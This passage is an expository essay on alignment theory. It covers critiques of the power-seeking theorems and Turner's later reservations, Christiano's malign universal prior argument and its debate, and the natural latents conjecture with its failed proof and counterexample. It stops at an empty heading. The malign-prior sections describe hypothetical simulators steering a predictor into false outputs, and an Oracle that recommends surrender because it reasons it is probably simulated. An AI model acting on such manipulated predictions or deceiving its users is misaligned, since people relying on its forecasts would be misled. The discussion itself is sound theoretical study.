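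Other philosophers have questioned the informal thesis. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. Turner and colleagues avoid this gap because their model defines reward and optimality, but anyone who uses Bostrom's wording still has to fill it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, although goal preservation is usually listed as a convergent aim.

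### Turner's later statements

In May 2023 Turner added a warning to the top of the original forum post, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" and saying that its picture of reward is unrealistic enough to harm readers' intuitions. He recommended the 2022 paper as a more realistic treatment. But in the 2024 memo he described himself as an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments", gave both papers as examples, and regretted having spent thousands of hours on the theorems.

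Turner did not retract the proofs or conclude that AI is safe. The memo excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. A commenter asked about a system trained for a very long time on the results of its actions, until it learned to pursue outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. Turner answered that this could be "a very bad idea", because training for agency may well produce it, though it wasn't obvious to him that disaster would follow by default. His worry is based on what such training rewards and doesn't require counting reward functions.

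Turner's warning is the first thing readers of the forum post see, but those who start from the philosophical literature may not come across it. Thorstad's 2026 paper treats the 2019 argument as the leading formal case for power-seeking, and its references include none of Turner's later posts.

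## The malign universal prior: an informal argument about an exactly defined object

The power-seeking theorems count possible goals without weighting them by likelihood. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed an exact weighting for hypotheses about data, now called the universal prior or Solomonoff prior. It assigns a probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that intelligent beings inside some of those programs could manipulate anyone who used the prior to make important decisions. Christiano's readers agree on the definition of the prior but still disagree about whether his argument works, and sometimes about what its conclusion is.

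### A sum over programs

The prior applies to strings of 0s and 1s, such as the output of a camera. Take a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, describes the prior probability M(x) as the chance that the machine's output begins with the string x. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so M(x) adds up one such term for each program p whose output begins with x:

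M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

To avoid double counting, the sum leaves out any program that merely adds bits to one it already includes.

To predict the next bit, one compares the values of M for the two possible continuations of the string. Suppose only two programs fit the data so far, a 10-bit program that continues with 0 and a 13-bit program that continues with 1. The first has 2³ = 8 times the weight of the second, so the next bit is 0 with probability 8/9. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a program that simulates a galaxy for a trillion years before it prints anything has the same weight as a program with the same number of bits that prints at once.

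The prior's main attraction is a limit on its errors. If a program of L bits generates the data, M gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−L), however long the sequence gets. That probability is the product of the probabilities M gives to each successive bit, so it falls by at least half whenever M gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less. This can happen at most L times. If L is 900, M makes at most 900 wrong guesses in an infinite sequence, but the bound doesn't determine when. Hutter contrasts these strong bounds on total error with much weaker ones on the error at any given moment.

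No program can compute M exactly, because that would require determining which programs eventually print x. Running more programs for longer gives better approximations of M from below, but no program can compute how close they are. The prior also depends on which universal machine is used, although switching machines changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits.

### Christiano's argument

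The forum post *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes how people might use such a prior. They plan to have someone think in a sealed room for a year and then record the person's conclusions as bits. They hope to get the conclusions now by using the prior to predict those bits. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth gives the name Predictoria to the universe where someone uses the prior, and Adversaria to the universe that interferes with it.

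1. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws. Running time costs nothing, so the simulations can last long enough for life to evolve.
2. In one of these universes, Adversaria, intelligent beings evolve, spread and discover that their physics is simple. They infer that programs which simulate their universe and print some feature of it, such as the state of one region at regular intervals, carry substantial weight in the prior.
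3. They care about what happens in other universes, so they look for places where someone is using the prior to make an important decision. They find Predictoria and simulate it.
4. They control the chosen feature so that the program prints exactly what Predictoria's sensor has recorded. The program therefore fits the data.
5. If this program is shorter than the shortest direct description of Predictoria's data, or not much longer, it has a large share of the weight.
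6. At the important moment, they make the program print something false, chosen so that Predictoria's people will act as they want.

Adversaria affects Predictoria only because Predictoria's people use a formula that includes programs simulating Adversaria. No signal passes between the universes. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* tells the story with humanity as the interfering civilisation. People spread through space, discover that a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) with perhaps 22 states describes all of physics, and start to consider who might be running it.

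### How many bits the attack can afford

Whether step 5 holds depends on program lengths. Let K(a) be the length of the shortest program that produces a, and K(a | b) the length when b is already available. In a reply to an earlier rebuttal by Wyeth, Wei Dai assumed for simplicity that both universes have the same physics, and compared these two sums:

- Predictoria: K(physics) + K(its starting conditions | physics) + K(pointer to Predictoria | the rest)
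- A simulation of it: K(physics) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions | physics) + K(pointer to the simulation | the rest)

The pointer specifies where in the universe the data come from. Adversaria's computers and intentions develop from its starting conditions, so they add nothing to the second sum. Dai concluded that the two sums should be nearly equal.

The invented figures below show how much depends on "nearly". They compare the direct program with one rival at a time.

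| | Predictoria | Adversaria, shorter pointer | Adversaria, longer pointer | Adversaria, shorter pointer but longer physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 400 | 400 | 400 | 440 |
| Starting conditions | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Pointer | 300 | 295 | 305 | 295 |
| Total bits | 900 | 895 | 905 | 935 |
| Adversaria's share of the weight | | 97% | 3% | 1 in 34 billion |

Changing a length of about 900 bits by ten bits takes Adversaria from near-total control to very little. Nobody knows these lengths for real universes to within a hundred bits, let alone ten, so the exact definition of M isn't enough to determine which column is right.

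Dai also supposed that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, each with about the same weight as the real Predictoria, so that together they outweigh it. But a pointer that has to pick out one of a trillion similar simulations needs about 40 extra bits, since 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion, and this cancels the gain. Running many simulations helps Adversaria only if the pointers to them stay short.

One reason to expect short pointers is that Adversaria's inhabitants simulate only decision-makers who use the prior. A direct program for Predictoria's data must specify that the data come from a sensor attached to someone making a decision, rather than from somewhere like the inside of a star. A program that reads Adversaria's output doesn't have to specify this separately. *Some problems with making induction benign* calls this advantage the "anthropic update" and treats it as the core of Christiano's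 argument.

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, guessed at the size of the attackers' advantage. Perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours them, and perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring all the other cases would save them 30 to 40 bits, enough to offset slightly more complicated physics but not much more complicated physics.

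### From "dominated" to "some influence"

Readers have taken the argument to establish different things. In 2018, Vlad Mikulik, who had long struggled with Christiano's post, restated the argument as a premise and a conclusion. The premise was that, for some strings, a program containing a reasoner who decides to print the string takes fewer bits to specify than the "intended generator", which for camera data would be a simulation of the universe plus the camera's location. The conclusion was that most of the prior probability of those strings comes from programs containing reasoners.

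Mikulik read Christiano as claiming that such beings dominate the whole prior. Mikulik doubted this, but found the weaker claim plausible for some strings. Mikulik also thought the beings would have little reason to tamper with the prior if they didn't expect anyone to act on it.

One commenter objected that a program can't deceive people about a particular string without specifying the string, so it would need all the information in the intended generator, plus a deceiver. A defender of the argument replied that the program only has to specify a universe in which life can spread, and the inhabitants then choose their own targets. If one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, choosing only among those saves about 50 bits. The objector granted that this greatly reduced the number of bits needed. The defender agreed that "the entire game is in the constants", meaning differences in program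 length like those in the table.

Xu used an invented programming language to explain why such a roundabout program might be the shortest. The language is Python, except that it ignores any letter or digit in a command unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. Text in quotation marks is exempt. The shortest way to write almost any program is therefore to type one command, `exec`, with each letter repeated ten times, and have it run an ordinary Python program stored as text. If the language had extra security features, the shortest programs would all bypass them. Simulating Adversaria may similarly be a detour that makes a program shorter.

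Xu also estimated how many bytes it would take to specify a universe with intelligent inhabitants. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die by a simple rule, and programmers have written it in as few as 6 bytes. Xu added 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 for a rule about which cell to read, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Allowing for error, Xu put the range at 10 to 1,000 bytes. Xu thought it would take at least a megabyte to describe the circumstances of someone making an important decision with a particular version of the prior.

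Nobody has shown that intelligent life can develop from an 8-by-8 pattern. Xu's evidence was a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and, in a related game, a 12-cell pattern that copies itself. The megabyte doesn't show whether Adversaria's program is shorter than the intended generator, because both have to account for the same circumstances.

Xu called the argument "closer to an existence claim than a for-all claim", because a single simple universe with interested inhabitants would be enough to give them a "non-trivial fraction" of an important prediction. One objection was that a program that predicts well and then lies must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu answered that nobody has to write the lie into the program, because the simulated inhabitants decide to lie. Another objection was that civilisations with opposite aims would cancel each other out. Xu replied that a program's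 weight falls so steeply with its length that one civilisation may outweigh all the others, and that a hundred equal rivals could agree that each will interfere with probability 1%.

### Do the error bounds rule the attack out?

John Wentworth objected in a review of Xu's post that the argument must be missing something, because the prior is guaranteed, with enough data, to predict as well as the best program in any computable world. Beings who keep printing false bits lose their weight, so in the long run they can keep their influence only if they never use it to distort predictions.

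But the guarantee applies only if a computable process generates the data. When Predictoria's people act on the predictions, their later data depend on M, which no program can compute, so the guarantee no longer holds. Wentworth therefore concluded that the danger comes from using the prior in certain settings, not from the prior alone. He expected the danger to disappear once researchers had a good theory of agents that are part of the world they predict.

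Someone replied that Adversaria could wait for decisions whose results nobody can check, and lie only about those. The bounds allow such a lie even when the data are computable. Suppose Adversaria has 97% of the weight, as in the table's second column, and prints one false bit at the critical moment. M then gives the true bit a probability of 1/33. This error uses about 5 of the 900 bits of error that the bounds allow over M's lifetime. If the true bit later arrives, it eliminates Adversaria's program and M recovers at once, but by then Predictoria's people have already made their decision.

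Wentworth agreed that feedback is important. He added that the main issue is whether people can tell which decision is correct, because they need to know this to prepare data that would expose the false programs before anyone relies on a prediction. The reply was that they also have to find the relevant situations in advance, or the first mistake may be fatal.

The same disagreement came up in the comments on Wyeth's 2025 post. A reader proposed a computable version of the prior, restricted to programs of limited length and running time, and relied on its error bound for safety. Another reader replied that hostile programs also have excellent average accuracy and can choose when to err, and offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the bound excludes them.

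### What do the inhabitants of Adversaria simulate?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) how step 3 could be possible. Adversaria is a computable universe, so nobody in it can compute M or simulate anyone in Predictoria who does. Adversaria's people may be able to simulate people in Predictoria who use a computable substitute, but the argument was about M, and nobody had shown that its conclusion also holds for the substitute.

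A practical substitute for M would probably differ from it by favouring programs that finish quickly, because people need answers in a limited time. A program that simulates a universe until it develops life is extremely slow, so Adversaria's inhabitants have little influence over the substitute, even though they can reason about it. They can influence M, but they can't calculate how anyone uses it.

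Self-reference is also a problem. If the substitute runs the program that contains Adversaria, Adversaria's inhabitants have to simulate Predictoria, which is simulating Adversaria. Each layer runs more slowly than the one outside it. By the time their simulation reaches the point where Predictoria reads their output, they may have produced that output long ago and be unable to change it.

A commenter replied that people often influence a process they can't reproduce. For example, one of ten experts advising a government doesn't need to build a copy of the government to guess what will make officials trust an adviser. On this view, theorists can assume that Adversaria's inhabitants approximate the prior well, and adjust for the differences later.

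In response, nostalgebraist compared two kinds of approximation in physics. In the first, neglecting a small effect changes the answer only slightly. In the second, it changes the answer fundamentally, as when a calculation of airflow around a wing leaves out the thin layer where the air sticks to the surface. Here, an approximate prior contains simulated users of a cruder approximation, which contains users of a still cruder one, and nobody knows whether this series converges. The commenter replied that nostalgebraist had "found the crux" and agreed that the argument would fail if the approximation was of the second kind, but thought it was probably of the first, since a chess program can play well even if it models its opponent's distant replies as random moves.

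In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), the philosopher Sven Neth gives another reason for caution about approximations. Versions of the prior based on different universal machines come to agree as data accumulate, but computable approximations don't always. So knowing that Adversaria has "a good approximation" isn't enough to tell us what it would predict.

The discussion then turned to reflective oracles, which Christiano had worked on. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and it answers at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. This makes the circular set-up consistent, but one reader doubted that Adversaria could send a message through it. If Adversaria's inhabitants do the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts, the only consistent prediction is a coin toss. If they do what it predicts, many predictions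 are consistent, and the set-up doesn't determine which one the oracle gives.

Another reader calculated that if only two of 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions were consistent, the oracle would still convey 99 bits. The doubter said the two of them needed a proper mathematical model to go further, and expected that setting one up would be hard because the situation was so unrealistic.

### Is the prior needed at all?

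David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thought that questions about uncomputable priors had distracted people from the main point. In his story, humanity must decide whether to fight some aliens or give up territory to them, and asks an honest, superintelligent Oracle how likely the President is to approve of each choice ten years later. The Oracle reasons that simulations of an Oracle in this situation take few resources to run, so it is probably in one. It also guesses that the civilisations running them tend to have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, and will show it an approving President only if it recommends giving up the territory.

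To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the Oracle thinks there is a 1% chance that it is in the real world, where the President would approve of war with probability 0.9 and of surrender with probability 0.2. In the simulations, the President approves only of surrender.

- War: 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.009
- Surrender: 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.992

The Oracle predicts approval for surrender. Matolcsi thinks the fault lies more with the question than with the Oracle, because the humans should have weighted each outcome by how much depends on it. If a decision in the real world matters a million times as much as one in a short simulation, war still scores 0.009 but surrender scores only about 0.002.

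This version avoids nostalgebraist's objection, since the simulators can live in an ordinary universe and nobody has to compute M. But the 1% figure no longer has a definition. Matolcsi himself says that in an infinite universe the proportion of simulated Oracles is undefined until someone chooses how to weight them, and that the universal prior is one such choice. His argument is easier to follow than Christiano's partly because it leaves this proportion undefined.

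Vanessa Kosoy had also argued, in a review of Xu's post, that the details of the universal prior were inessential. She thought the attack needs an AI that favours simple explanations, can reason about which civilisations exist in other universes, and is "cartesian". A cartesian AI looks for theories of its own observations, as if it stood outside the world, so each theory must include a rule connecting physics to what the AI observes. Hypotheses about simulators can supply that rule with little added complexity. Kosoy and Matolcsi both thought Xu's title was wrong to blame the universal prior, but Kosoy thought the attack would threaten any sufficiently powerful AI of this kind, while Matolcsi thought that probably none of this matters in practice, at least for some time.

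Kosoy left a formal analysis for later and explained why it would be difficult. A realistic AI has to reason about universes too large for it to simulate. Solomonoff induction, which means predicting with the universal prior, avoids this problem by assuming unlimited computing power, but then it can't exist in any of the universes it learns about.

### How Wyeth changed his mind

In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Wyeth wrote that he didn't believe the argument, with or without the universal prior, because it was too informal and intuition was a poor guide to program lengths. He also saw no attack in what the argument described. He thought the prior's probabilities were correct, so if it assigned a high probability to being in a simulation, people should too.

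By April 2025 Wyeth had partly changed his mind. He credits conversations with Demski, Kosoy, Scott Garrabrant and above all Sam Eisenstat at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University. Eisenstat's way of putting the argument finally made sense to him. People know that anything making predictions about their universe is a physical part of it. The universal prior doesn't include this assumption, so under it, data from a sensor on a thinking machine is a surprising coincidence that a hypothesis about simulators can explain. The high probability it assigns to Adversaria may therefore be a mistake that people needn't make.

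Kosoy's review had made nearly the same point in writing, and Wyeth notes that he already knew the underlying fact. In person, someone could find out which step Wyeth was rejecting and rephrase it. His post gives later readers only the conclusion of that exchange.

Wyeth now accepts that the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed". He compares it to telling someone that they are surprisingly lucky to be a conscious being and not a rock, and that a conscious creator who takes an interest in them would explain it. He still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice, because so much has to go right for Adversaria:

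- Its physics must be simple, and life must evolve there without the program specifying it. If the program had to describe intelligence directly, it would be shorter to point to the predictor in Predictoria.
- Life must evolve fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may take too many bits. Demski noticed this obstacle.
- The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake, and must have enough computing power to do it.
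- They may have to coordinate with rival civilisations that they can't fully predict.

Predictoria, for its part, must be computable and preferably simple, and its people must be able to work out what Adversaria wants.

The attack also weakens over time. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so the moments that Adversaria can single out briefly become rarer. Each time one passes without interference, Predictoria's people gain evidence that they aren't in a simulation of this kind. Dai had suggested that the simulators could avoid this weakening by abandoning each finished simulation and starting a new one from an undisturbed copy of Predictoria.

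That can't work forever if Predictoria is computable. The weights of all programs add up to at most 1, so the total weight of programs that make their first wrong prediction after a given date approaches zero as the date moves later, while the weight of the correct program stays fixed. But this doesn't establish how fast the total shrinks, and Wyeth concedes that fear of Adversaria could influence decisions for many years.

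### The step without a model

The definition of M specifies what a program's weight is, but Christiano's argument also depends on what the inhabitants of some programs would do. In steps 3 and 4, beings who can't compute M must predict how someone else will use it, well enough to choose an output that serves their aims. None of these accounts formalizes that step. A formal version would have to specify what Predictoria's people compute in place of M, what Adversaria's inhabitants know about it, and how the choices made in one world affect the predictions made in the other. Someone would still have to compare the program lengths.

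One commenter on Wyeth's post defined a simulating agent as malign if, given the user's observations, the world in which it runs a deceptive simulation is more probable than the real one. The commenter then wanted to show that a user with a better decision theory could remove the simulators' motive by refusing to be influenced. But that argument relied on a logical counterfactual, which the commenter said could not be formalized in a comment. The reader who had asked for an explanation couldn't tell which fact the user was supposed to imagine being different. The reader also objected that the user needs beliefs before applying any decision theory, and that those beliefs may already be malign.

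In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) make a neighbouring problem more precise. They study AIXI, an ideal agent that chooses its actions using the universal prior, and try to state and prove common claims about how it fails when it is part of its own environment. They concentrate on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. This is close to the gap that Eisenstat's explanation relied on, but a theorem about an agent's model of itself doesn't establish that a distant civilisation could exploit it. LessWrong's page *Malign Prior Arguments*, which Demski edited in February 2026, lists ten posts on the subject, the most recent by Wyeth in April 2025.

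## Natural latents: a failed proof, a counterexample and a machine-checked repair

Christiano's argument has no formal model of its key step, so its critics have nothing exact to refute. By contrast, John Wentworth and David Lorell, who wrote *Why Not Subagents?*, had by 2025 a conjecture from their work on abstraction that was precise enough for a single counterexample to refute. They published a proof, and two readers found a flaw in it. A year after the first proof, Lorell posted another, which Lean had checked but Lorell had not read closely.

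### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction discards most of the detail about a system and keeps a summary that is useful for prediction. An engineer, for example, can ignore the electrons in a computer chip and track only the voltages. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different human, animal and artificial minds arrive at roughly the same summaries. A mouse fleeing a cat can ignore the position of each of the cat's hairs, because the effects of such small details soon fade, but the cat's position and direction matter to the mouse and to almost anything else nearby. If AI systems learn the concepts that people use, it should be easier to find those concepts inside them and to direct the systems towards what people value.

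Wentworth developed the idea in a long series of posts that mixed theorems, conjectures and intuitions. Jenner, Lang and Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, sorted these into two claims that readers often conflated. The first is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, and the second is that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, which can be recovered from many separate parts of a system. For example, a gear's rotation speed is redundant because any small patch of the gear reveals it.

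The reviewers divided these claims into nine smaller ones and asked which of them the theorems supported. They wrote out full proofs of two of Wentworth's results, including the "telephone theorem", which concerns the information that survives along an endless chain of variables. But they found no theorem showing that different minds converge, that abstractions come in separate units, or that good summaries are small. Wentworth had called the claim about small summaries "basically proven", and later agreed that this was too strong. He had also told the reviewers that another of his proofs was wrong, and that he thought there was an 80% chance that the statement it was meant to prove was false.

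Jenner and colleagues wanted more precision because a critic of a vague claim has to refute every version of it that a defender might have meant. One counterexample is enough to refute a formal claim, and everyone can then ask whether the claim can be patched. Wentworth had written that he was ignoring some mathematical subtleties and "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later", but according to the reviewers, none had.

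One forum reader also objected to the name of the hypothesis. The reader noticed that defenders didn't count systems with different abstractions as evidence against the hypothesis, asked what they would count, and suggested that people stop using the name.

### Mediation and redundancy

Natural latents are a later attempt to define such abstractions. A latent is a variable that someone uses to explain what they observe without observing it directly. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses the example of a biased die that someone rolls 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The bias of the die approximately satisfies two conditions:

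- **Mediation:** for someone who knows the bias, the first 1,000 rolls give no further help in predicting the second 1,000.
- **Redundancy:** either batch of rolls is enough to estimate the bias.

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Mediation means it contains everything the two batches share, and redundancy means it contains nothing else. Any two natural latents for the same observations therefore carry approximately the same information.

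*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses this to prove a result about translation. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, and each explains the connection between the observations with a latent that satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any such latent Bob uses. Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee, because Bob could use either observation as his latent, so Alice's must be recoverable from either one alone.

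The theorem also covers approximate cases. In one example, Carol knows nothing about a coin's bias and flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that if she saw only the second batch, she would have an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair toss. The theorem then implies that someone who knew only the bias would have, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

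Applying this to real minds requires modelling assumptions that the theorem can't establish. Alice and Bob must divide the world into the same two observations, and Jenner and colleagues had already shown that redundancy can depend on the division. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Each particle's position reveals which side the other is on, so the system contains redundant information. The redundancy disappears if the same system is described by the midpoint between the particles and the gap between them. The reviewers also pointed out that information theory ignores how much computation is needed to extract information. A scrambled message contains all the information in the original even if no computer could unscramble it, so Alice's concept could be a function of Bob's that nobody could compute.

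### The $500 conjecture

Wentworth and Lorell had two versions of the redundancy condition, and the conjecture connected them. Let H(Λ | X₁) be the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about a latent Λ after observing X₁, and let I(A; B | C) be the number of bits of information that A and B share given C. Both versions use I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) to measure the failure of mediation, but they measure the failure of redundancy differently.

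| | Redundancy errors | Zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | I(Λ; X₂ \| X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ \| X₂) | after either observation, the other adds nothing about Λ |
| Deterministic | H(Λ \| X₁) and H(Λ \| X₂) | either observation determines Λ |

Attaching an unrelated random number to a latent doesn't change the stochastic errors, because the die rolls carry no information about the number. But the deterministic errors grow, because no batch of rolls determines the number. The later decimal places of the die's bias cause a similar problem, because 1,000 rolls aren't enough to determine them.

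Deterministic latents have simpler proofs and give a cleaner guarantee of translation, but stochastic ones seemed to cover more cases. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of their conjecture that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with error ε, a deterministic one exists with error roughly ε. An error two or three times as large was acceptable, but the bound had to hold for every ε and shrink to zero along with it. A second offer, *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, concerned a related claim. Solving that problem with good enough error bounds would also have settled the first conjecture.

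The conjecture is easy to prove when the errors are exactly zero. The possible values of X₁ and X₂ can be arranged in a grid. If an exact natural latent exists, the grid divides into blocks so that each value of X₁ and each value of X₂ appears in only one block, and X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block. The block's label is then a deterministic natural latent.

When small errors are allowed, the blocks are no longer clearly separated. One reader imagined 32 coins with different biases, labelled in order of bias with five-digit binary numbers from 00000 to 11111. Someone picks a coin and tosses it in two batches of 200. The reader suggested keeping only the first digit of the label, which the tosses usually reveal. The reply was that the first digit no longer satisfies mediation, because two coins with the same first digit can still have very different biases. Keeping more digits improves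 mediation but makes the label harder to infer. A proof along these lines would have to show that some cut-off always works well enough.

A smaller case shows how large the multiple is. A fair coin lands out of sight, and two cameras report the result. Each camera is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the other. The observations are the two reports, which agree 90.5% of the time.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors | Total |
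|---|---|---|---|
| The coin, stochastic version | 0 | 0.167 + 0.167 | 0.333 |
| The coin, deterministic version | 0 | 0.286 + 0.286 | 0.573 |
| A copy of the first report | 0 | 0 + 0.453 | 0.453 |
| A constant, which records nothing | 0.547 | 0 + 0 | 0.547 |

The last two latents are functions of the reports and have the same errors under both versions. No other function of the reports has a total error below 0.453, which is 1.36 times the coin's total of 0.333. So if the conjecture is true for total errors, its multiple must be at least 1.36.

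### The proof that gave nine

Wentworth and Lorell spent most of four months on their own problem and posted a proof on 22 August 2025. The proof gave a factor of nine. They closed the bounty and planned to stop using stochastic latents almost entirely.

The proof had two stages. The first, called resampling, replaces the latent with a new draw from its probabilities given a single observation. In the camera example, this means drawing a new coin result that matches the first report 95% of the time, without using the second report. Once the first report is known, the second adds no information about the new result, so one redundancy error falls to zero. The other redundancy error rises from 0.167 to 0.286, and the mediation error rises from 0 to 0.119. The proof had to limit such increases in every possible case.

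The second stage adjusts the latent until no error can be reduced without increasing another. Wentworth and Lorell showed that if two values of such a latent can both occur with the same observation, merging them increases none of the errors. When no such pairs are left, the latent is a function of the observations.

The limit on resampling came from one of their earlier posts, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. All the stochastic errors are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. The KL divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is the average of log(P/Q), with outcomes weighted by their probability under P. It measures how much worse Q is than P at predicting outcomes that follow P. Unlike a distance, it doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the divergence from P to Q can exceed the sum of the divergences from P to a third distribution and from that distribution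 to Q.

Wentworth and Lorell therefore switched to the straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities. When two distributions are nearly the same, their KL divergence is about twice the square of that distance. The new error corresponded to a route with three legs, each at most √ε long in suitable units. The whole route was therefore at most 3√ε long, and squaring that gave a bound of 9ε.

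They still had to show that the distributions were nearly the same. To do this, they replaced the latent with a blank most of the time, which shrinks every error by the same factor. A bound that held for tiny errors would then hold for errors of any size.

### How two readers found the flaw

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had intended to try for the bounty, but the August proof appeared just before they started, as they explain in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. They decided to work through the proof and try to lower its bound of nine. They had checked the argument carefully and felt confident of every step when a numerical search produced a case with a ratio above ten. One of them assumed the program was wrong and spent a full day looking for the bug.

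Wentworth and Lorell had also found real counterexamples in their own searches but, like Harwood and Gillen, had trusted the proof and blamed numerical error. The suspicion was reasonable because the examples put almost all the probability on one outcome. In one later version, some of the probabilities were as small as 10⁻⁹¹, far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to handle safely. Harwood and Gillen discovered that the counterexamples were real by repeating the calculation with symbolic algebra software, and posted the result in mid-October 2025.

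The mistake was in the blanking trick. The square-root formula works only if the *ratio* of the two probabilities is close to one. Blanking brings their *difference* close to zero but doesn't change their ratio. Suppose an outcome has probability 0.2 under one distribution and 0.0002 under the other. Shrinking both a thousandfold gives 0.0002 and 0.0000002, and the first is still a thousand times the second. The true divergence is then about 3.15 times what the formula gives, and further shrinking doesn't reduce that factor.

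In updates under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell first replied that the troublesome term was not obviously fatal, because it shrinks too. After studying the code, they agreed that the step was invalid. They then found that increasing one parameter of the example made the ratio grow without limit, so a larger constant could not fix the result. They wrote that they were more than 80% confident this was a "fundamental and fatal flaw" for a large part of their theory.

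Harwood and Gillen reported a ratio of 9.77 for an example that also took the mediation error into account, but Wentworth and Lorell ran the same parameters and got about 3.4. They cleared up the discrepancy within a few messages in the thread. Harwood and Gillen had divided by the largest of the original errors, while Wentworth and Lorell had divided by their sum. Both figures were correct, and both contradicted a pattern that the original post had reported from numerical tests.

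The counterexample refuted the claim about resampling but left open the conjecture, which might have had a different proof. It didn't affect the theorems about translation, which concern deterministic latents from the start. But the forum announcement of *Natural Latents* had cited the August proof as the reason the paper could use deterministic latents without losing generality, so a note was added withdrawing that claim.

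### Searching for a counterexample to the conjecture

People had looked for counterexamples to the conjecture itself since the bounty opened. An early commenter constructed two variables for which several obvious deterministic latents had errors more than five times the stochastic error. After another reader found a mistake in the reasoning, the commenter corrected the description and rechecked the figures. But the original list omitted a latent that records only whether both variables equal 1, and its error was only about 2.5 times the stochastic error. Refuting the conjecture requires ruling out every function of the observations, not just the ones on a list.

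Harwood and Gillen searched more systematically and became more optimistic than Wentworth and Lorell. Harwood reports in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that two crude latents are always available. A copy of one variable has a total error equal to the uncertainty that remains about that variable once the other is known, so it works well when the variables nearly match. A constant has a total error equal to the information the two variables share, so it works well when they are nearly independent.

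Gillen then used a computer to find the best latents of both kinds for a family of distributions ranging from perfect correlation to none. The best deterministic latent was always close to the better of the two crude ones, and its error never appeared to exceed twice the best stochastic error. Harwood suggested proving that no stochastic latent can do much better than the crude ones. That can't work for every pair of variables, because if each variable consists of a shared random bit and a private one, the shared bit is an exact natural latent, while a copy and a constant each have an error of one bit. But the searches gave good reason to think the conjecture was true and only the proof had failed.

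### A repair with a different error measure

On 31 October 2025 Lorell published a partial repair, which still used resampling but measured errors by the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. The JS divergence between two distributions is the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to their mean.

The choice of measure matters when one distribution gives an outcome a probability near zero and the other doesn't, for example when P gives it one in a million and Q gives it one in ten.

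| | P gives one in a million | P gives one in a trillion trillion |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from P to Q | 0.15 bits | 0.15 bits |
| KL divergence from Q to P | 1.52 bits | 7.50 bits |
| JS divergence | 0.05 bits | 0.05 bits |

A commenter suggested that the original theorem failed because its assumption and conclusion weighted errors by different probabilities. The theorem assumed a limit on an error weighted by the old probabilities, so rare outcomes hardly counted. But resampling can make a rare outcome common, and the conclusion weighted the new error by the new probabilities. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence weights both distributions equally and never exceeds one bit.

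Its square root is also a true distance, so the square root of the total error over several steps is at most the sum of the square roots of the errors at each step. Lorell proved that after resampling, one redundancy error is zero and the other is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)², where ε₁ and ε₂ are the original redundancy errors. A similar limit holds for mediation. If all the original errors equal ε, the limit is (3√ε)² = 9ε, the same number as in the failed proof.

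This repaired the first stage, but not the conjecture, because the second stage still used KL divergence. Lorell was unsure whether the whole theory should switch measures and wanted a better reason to switch than that the proof worked. One reader objected to choosing a measure for its symmetry, arguing that KL divergence is asymmetric because it measures the loss from using a false distribution when another is true. Another reader asked what that means for subjective probabilities, where neither distribution is the true one. A third had an AI model write a program to search for counterexamples to the new theorem, reported that it found none, and admitted they had not read the code.

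### The Lean proof

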